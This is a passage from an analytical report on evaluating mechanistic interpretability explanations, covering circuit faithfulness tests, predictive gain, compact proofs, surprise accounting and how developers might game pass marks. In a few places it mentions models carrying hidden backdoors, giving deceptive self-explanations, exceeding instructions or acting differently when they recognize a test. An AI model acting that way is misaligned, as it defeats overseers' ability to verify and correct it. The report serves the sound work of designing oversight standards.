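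This limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, and attackers look for untested prompts. A developer could also get a similar limit without interpretability, by running the model on 300,000 prompts and finding no harmful output. A circuit explanation adds to that evidence only if it gives good grounds for predicting what the model will do outside the sample.

Those grounds usually consist of many claims, and any of them could be wrong. If an explanation makes 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

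0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

If an explanation makes 20 independent claims, each must be about 99.7% likely for the whole explanation to be 95% likely. In practice, claims about one model are seldom independent. Suppose each claim is 95% likely. If a single mistake, such as a bad choice of test prompts, would make all 20 false together, the chance that they are all true could be as high as 95%. If no two claims could be false at the same time, that chance could be as low as zero.

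### What a pass could prove

A standard doesn't have to be a minimum average score. The main alternatives prove different things and have different costs:

| Standard | What a pass shows | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | The circuit matches the model on typical prompts | Cheap, but rare failures hardly affect it |
| Worst-case score | Even the largest gap anyone found is small | Needs a thorough search, and covers only the inputs searched |
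| Comparison with random circuits | The circuit is better than an arbitrary selection of components | Many extra runs, and a fairly low bar |
| Prediction of unseen behaviour | The explanation contains information about what the model will do | Needs new tests and a good baseline |
| Proved performance bound | The model reaches a minimum performance over a whole set of inputs | So far works only on very small models |
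| Surprise accounting | How much of a behaviour still looks like a coincidence | No working method for large models |

Any simplified explanation will be badly wrong on some input, so a workable worst-case standard would have to restrict the inputs or allow a stated share of exceptions. The sampling guarantees described earlier for the worst IOI prompts could show whether a circuit stays within that share.

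### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score means more when we know what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They drew 100 random circuits and tested whether a published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all the circuits that could be drawn this way. To keep the chance of a false positive below 5%, the test requires the published circuit to beat at least 96 of the 100.

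The IOI and year-range circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the connections will almost always lack some that the task needs. The result is good evidence that researchers found connections that matter, but not that they correctly described what those connections do.

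Shi and colleagues also designed three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit. They allowed anything from 40% to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the model on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's performance on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing one from an irrelevant path added at random.

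They applied these to two compiled programs, whose correct circuits are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year range | Fail | Fail | Fail |

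Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. They also contain many unnecessary connections, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of those in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the year-range circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

These tests would need changes before a regulator could rely on them. The equivalence test considers only whether the circuit or the full model did better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit that was 0.01 logits worse than the model on every prompt would fail, while one with huge errors in both directions could pass. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit also passes unless the data show that it falls short, so testing fewer prompts makes it easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. A safety standard should treat a circuit as inadequate until the developer has data showing otherwise.

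Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality. For the IOI and year-range tasks, ablating the whole model with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### Predicting what the model will do

If someone understands a model, they should be able to predict its behaviour better than someone who doesn't. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a score on this idea, though they applied it to explanations that language models write about their own answers, not to circuits. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The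 score is

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations were useful on average, but 5% to 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. A standard based only on the average gain would not account for those cases.

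We can apply the same formula to the IOI circuit. Guessing that GPT-2 small always picks the right name is correct on 99.12% of prompts. The simple rule in the IOI explanation makes exactly the same predictions, so its gain is zero. Running the 26-head circuit and using its answers is slightly worse:

(0.9875 − 0.9912) ÷ (1 − 0.9912) ≈ −0.4

The explanation is better for predicting the effects of interventions. It correctly implies that patching the S-Inhibition heads can make the model switch names, which someone who knew only that the model is usually right couldn't have predicted. So the explanation contains information about how GPT-2 small works, but that information doesn't help people predict the model's answers on new prompts.

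The choice of new prompts matters a lot. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing one detail at a time is too easy a test, because it doesn't show how several details interact. Artificial changes can also produce inputs that make no sense, such as a medically impossible patient. Mayne and colleagues therefore took their question pairs from real datasets and let each pair differ in up to two details. To support a safety claim, the prompts would also have to include situations where the dangerous behaviour could plausibly occur.

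A circuit explanation should also outperform methods that require less work. If the model's own explanations predict its behaviour just as well, the circuit adds little to prediction. It could still be valuable as a check on whether those explanations are deceptive.

### Proving a minimum level of performance

Testing more prompts never rules out a failure on an untested one, but a mathematical proof can cover every prompt in a stated set. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a tiny transformer to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The model has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLPs. Its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

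The explanation is that the head gives any number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, so nearly all the attention goes to the largest number, which the head then copies to the output.

One way to prove the model's accuracy, which requires no understanding of the model, is to test all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model is made up of separate paths. Gross and colleagues showed that if the model gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get the related four-number sequences right. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst case for everything else.

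Assuming the worst amounts to a particularly harsh kind of ablation, which gives the unexplained parts whatever values would hurt the model most. These are some of the results, averaged over 151 trained models:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the paths and test fewer cases | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
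| The same, without a technique for tightening the bound | About 2 million | 34.9% |

All the proofs are about the same models, which are 99.92% accurate. The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because the explanation simplifies the model and the proof has to allow for every error this might cause. Among proofs of the same type, the proved accuracy tended to be higher when the simplification matched the model more closely. The proved accuracy can therefore serve as a score for the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of causal explanations found by other methods.

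This standard is attractive because it doesn't depend on a sample or on a favourable type of ablation. But Gross and colleagues tested it only on toy models, and they identify small unexplained errors as a major obstacle to applying it to larger models. Suppose 100 components each have an error of up to 0.1 logits. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1. A proof must cover the case where they all point the same way, which gives a total of 10. That is far more than the average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI, so the proof would establish nothing, even if the model worked well.

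A proof also needs a precise definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but there is no agreed formal definition of "does not deceive the user". Even if there were, the proof would hold only for the stated set or distribution of inputs.

### Counting what is still surprising

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* welcomes the work on compact proofs but argues that provable guarantees will not be workable for large networks. The centre, a non-profit research organisation, wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations. These assume that errors are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection, and they can be revised when somebody does. In the example with 100 components, a heuristic explanation would estimate a total error of around 1 instead of 10.

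To measure how good such an explanation is, the centre proposes surprise accounting. An explanation should make a behaviour less surprising without relying on too many coincidences of its own:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An outcome with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits. The centre's example is a network of logic gates that has 8 on-off inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. If nobody can explain why, each of the 256 results is a coincidence with 1 bit of surprise.

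| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that the two halves of the network always give opposite answers, so one half must be TRUE and the final OR must be TRUE as well. The explanation in the third row is true but hardly reduces the total, because describing the pattern adds nearly as much as it removes.

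Surprise accounting is a less arbitrary way to decide when an explanation is good enough. The Alignment Research Center suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A long list of facts could then count as a good explanation if the model just memorized them.

But even the best possible explanation can describe a dangerous model, so a score in bits of surprise can't replace a judgement about harm. The default assumption that unexplained parts are unrelated is also risky if somebody has hidden something in the model. The centre expects to have to build explanations alongside training, partly to deal with hidden backdoors. A developer who wanted this kind of evidence before resuming a run might therefore need to have started collecting it before the halt.

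None of this is ready for use on a frontier model. The Alignment Research Center still describes its work on formal mechanistic explanations as theoretical research. According to *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of that work, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. If the research succeeded, it could help with behaviours too rare to find by testing random prompts.

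### Five dimensions, applied to IOI

Since no single measure is enough, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every explanation on five dimensions. They recommend this protocol:

1. Choose the model, layers and behaviours, and write a set of tests with clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions or single neurons.
3. Apply the method several times with different random seeds and settings.
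4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all the results, including failures and behaviours that remain unexplained.

Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for a developer to choose a threshold that its explanation has already met. The IOI circuit wasn't evaluated under this protocol, but we can use results from earlier sections to estimate how it would do.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence on IOI | Likely result |
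|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components' importance scores match their real effects? | Patching the S-Inhibition heads has about 95% of the effect of changing the whole prompt | Pass for the main heads |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | 87% of the logit difference, but 15.2% of the model's errors | Pass on average, fail on errors |
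| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Scores range from below 0% to above 100%, and 73.2% of pairs of analyses disagree | Fail |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The circuit beats random circuits, but fails the independence test | Mixed |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | The simple rule is no better than guessing that the model is always right | Fail for predicting answers |

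A circuit can pass a test of attribution faithfulness despite a serious omission. The Backup Name Movers have little effect in the intact model, so a method that gives them low importance scores matches their effects well, and a circuit that left them out would not score worse.

Specificity, which is part of causal validity, is harder to assess because it depends on the other behaviours in the comparison:

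specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and all control behaviours

Suppose ablating a circuit changes the target behaviour by 2.0 and each control behaviour by 0.2. With 4 control behaviours, specificity, the target's share of the total change, is 2.0 ÷ 2.8, or 0.71. With 19, the same circuit scores 2.0 ÷ 5.8, or 0.34. A fixed cut-off for specificity is therefore meaningless unless the list of control behaviours is fixed too.

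*GKnow* shows why specificity matters. In Llama-3.1, a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes had a perfect faithfulness score of 1.0 on prompts where a pronoun such as "she" determines the gender. Veloso and Schütze found that disabling the neurons most relevant to gender bias sharply reduced the model's ability to get factual gender right. A developer who tested only the stereotype prompts might have thought they had found a separate bias mechanism that they could safely remove.

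An average of the five dimensions would be a poor standard, because strong attribution faithfulness could make up for a complete lack of stability. A better rule would set a minimum for each dimension that the decision depends on. Barez and colleagues don't claim to know those minimums. They describe the framework as a starting point and warn that measuring all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies.

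### Three claims that need different bars

The right bar depends on what the developer claims to understand.

| Claim | What the explanation must cover | Evidence that could support it | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism is understood | A stated kind of prompt | Tests of location and function, stable results, and better performance than random circuits | Close for some small models and simple tasks |
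| A class of dangerous behaviour is understood | Every route to that behaviour, including under attack | Correct predictions of hundreds of real failures that the researchers had not seen | No circuit described so far comes close |
| The whole model is understood | Everything the model can do | Unclear, because nobody can list its abilities | Far out of reach |

For a claim to understand one mechanism, an average faithfulness score is useful as long as the developer states the prompts and the test. An 85% score might be enough if it comes with evidence for each component's function. The induction circuit that Shi and colleagues studied is a reasonable candidate for such a claim because it passed two of their three strict tests. But the claim alone provides little evidence about safety, because the model may have other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

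A claim of understanding might cover **a class of dangerous behaviour**, such as exceeding instructions or behaving differently when the model recognizes a test. Average agreement is the wrong measure for such a claim. If the behaviour occurs on 1 prompt in 100,000, a rule that always predicts its absence agrees with the model 99.999% of the time but misses every dangerous case. An explanation that flags 1% of prompts, including every dangerous one, agrees with the model only about 99% of the time but is far more useful.

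The developer should therefore report the share of dangerous cases that the explanation correctly predicts, and its rate of false alarms. If the explanation correctly predicted all of 300 independent dangerous cases, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of them. The published IOI circuit reproduces 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors.

If these cases occur on 1 prompt in 100,000, collecting 300 of them by random testing would take about 30 million prompts. Testers could search for them deliberately, but then the cases would no longer be a random sample, and the 1% limit would apply only to the kinds of failure testers know how to find. Independent teams using different methods could reduce this problem but not remove it.

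The explanation also has to cover every way the model can produce the behaviour. A developer that resumes training would have to repeat the tests as the model changes.

Some proposed conditions for ending a halt, such as explaining a model's outputs with an exhaustive set of features, come close to requiring an explanation of the whole model. Such an explanation would contain a very large number of claims. Even with only 1,000 independent claims, each would have to be 99.995% likely to be correct for the whole explanation to be 95% likely to be correct. Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, falls far short of that standard.

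The claim about dangerous behaviour is the most relevant to a decision to resume training. Circuit evidence doesn't have to support that claim on its own if the developer can show that monitoring and behavioural tests cover the cases the circuit explanations miss.

### When a score becomes a pass mark

If a company could resume a valuable training run by scoring 90%, it would have a strong incentive to reach that score by any method available. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes Goodhart's law, the general problem that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The paper applies this to AI benchmarks, where scores increasingly reflect efforts to optimize them instead of the ability they were supposed to detect. As its title suggests, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia and colleagues, 2023) extends the concern to scores for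 explanations.

For circuits, the simplest way to raise a score is to repeat the analysis. Suppose an inadequate explanation has a 20% chance of passing any one reasonable version of the test. If a developer tries ten versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A developer can also raise the faithfulness score by making the circuit larger, since the whole model always scores 100%. A pass mark for faithfulness therefore needs a limit on circuit size, and the developer should have to disclose every analysis it ran.

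A developer could also improve the test result by changing the model. If they trained it while repeatedly ablating everything outside a chosen set of heads, those heads would learn to do the task alone, and the circuit would get an excellent faithfulness score. But on ordinary prompts, the model might still rely mainly on its other components and use the trained heads only as a backup. The circuit would then be an incomplete explanation of how the model normally works, despite its high score.

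Some training of this kind is legitimate. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier also came from changing the training process, and their circuits are smaller and easier to read. To tell legitimate training from cheating, an auditor could use tests that played no part in training, such as other types of ablation or predicting behaviour on new prompts. The explanation should do well on these tests if the model has become easier to understand, but probably won't if the developer has only optimized the score.

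This suggests that the auditor, not the developer, should choose the final prompts and interventions after the developer has committed to an explanation in writing. Even a private test becomes less reliable if a developer can keep resubmitting, because each result reveals a little more about what passes.
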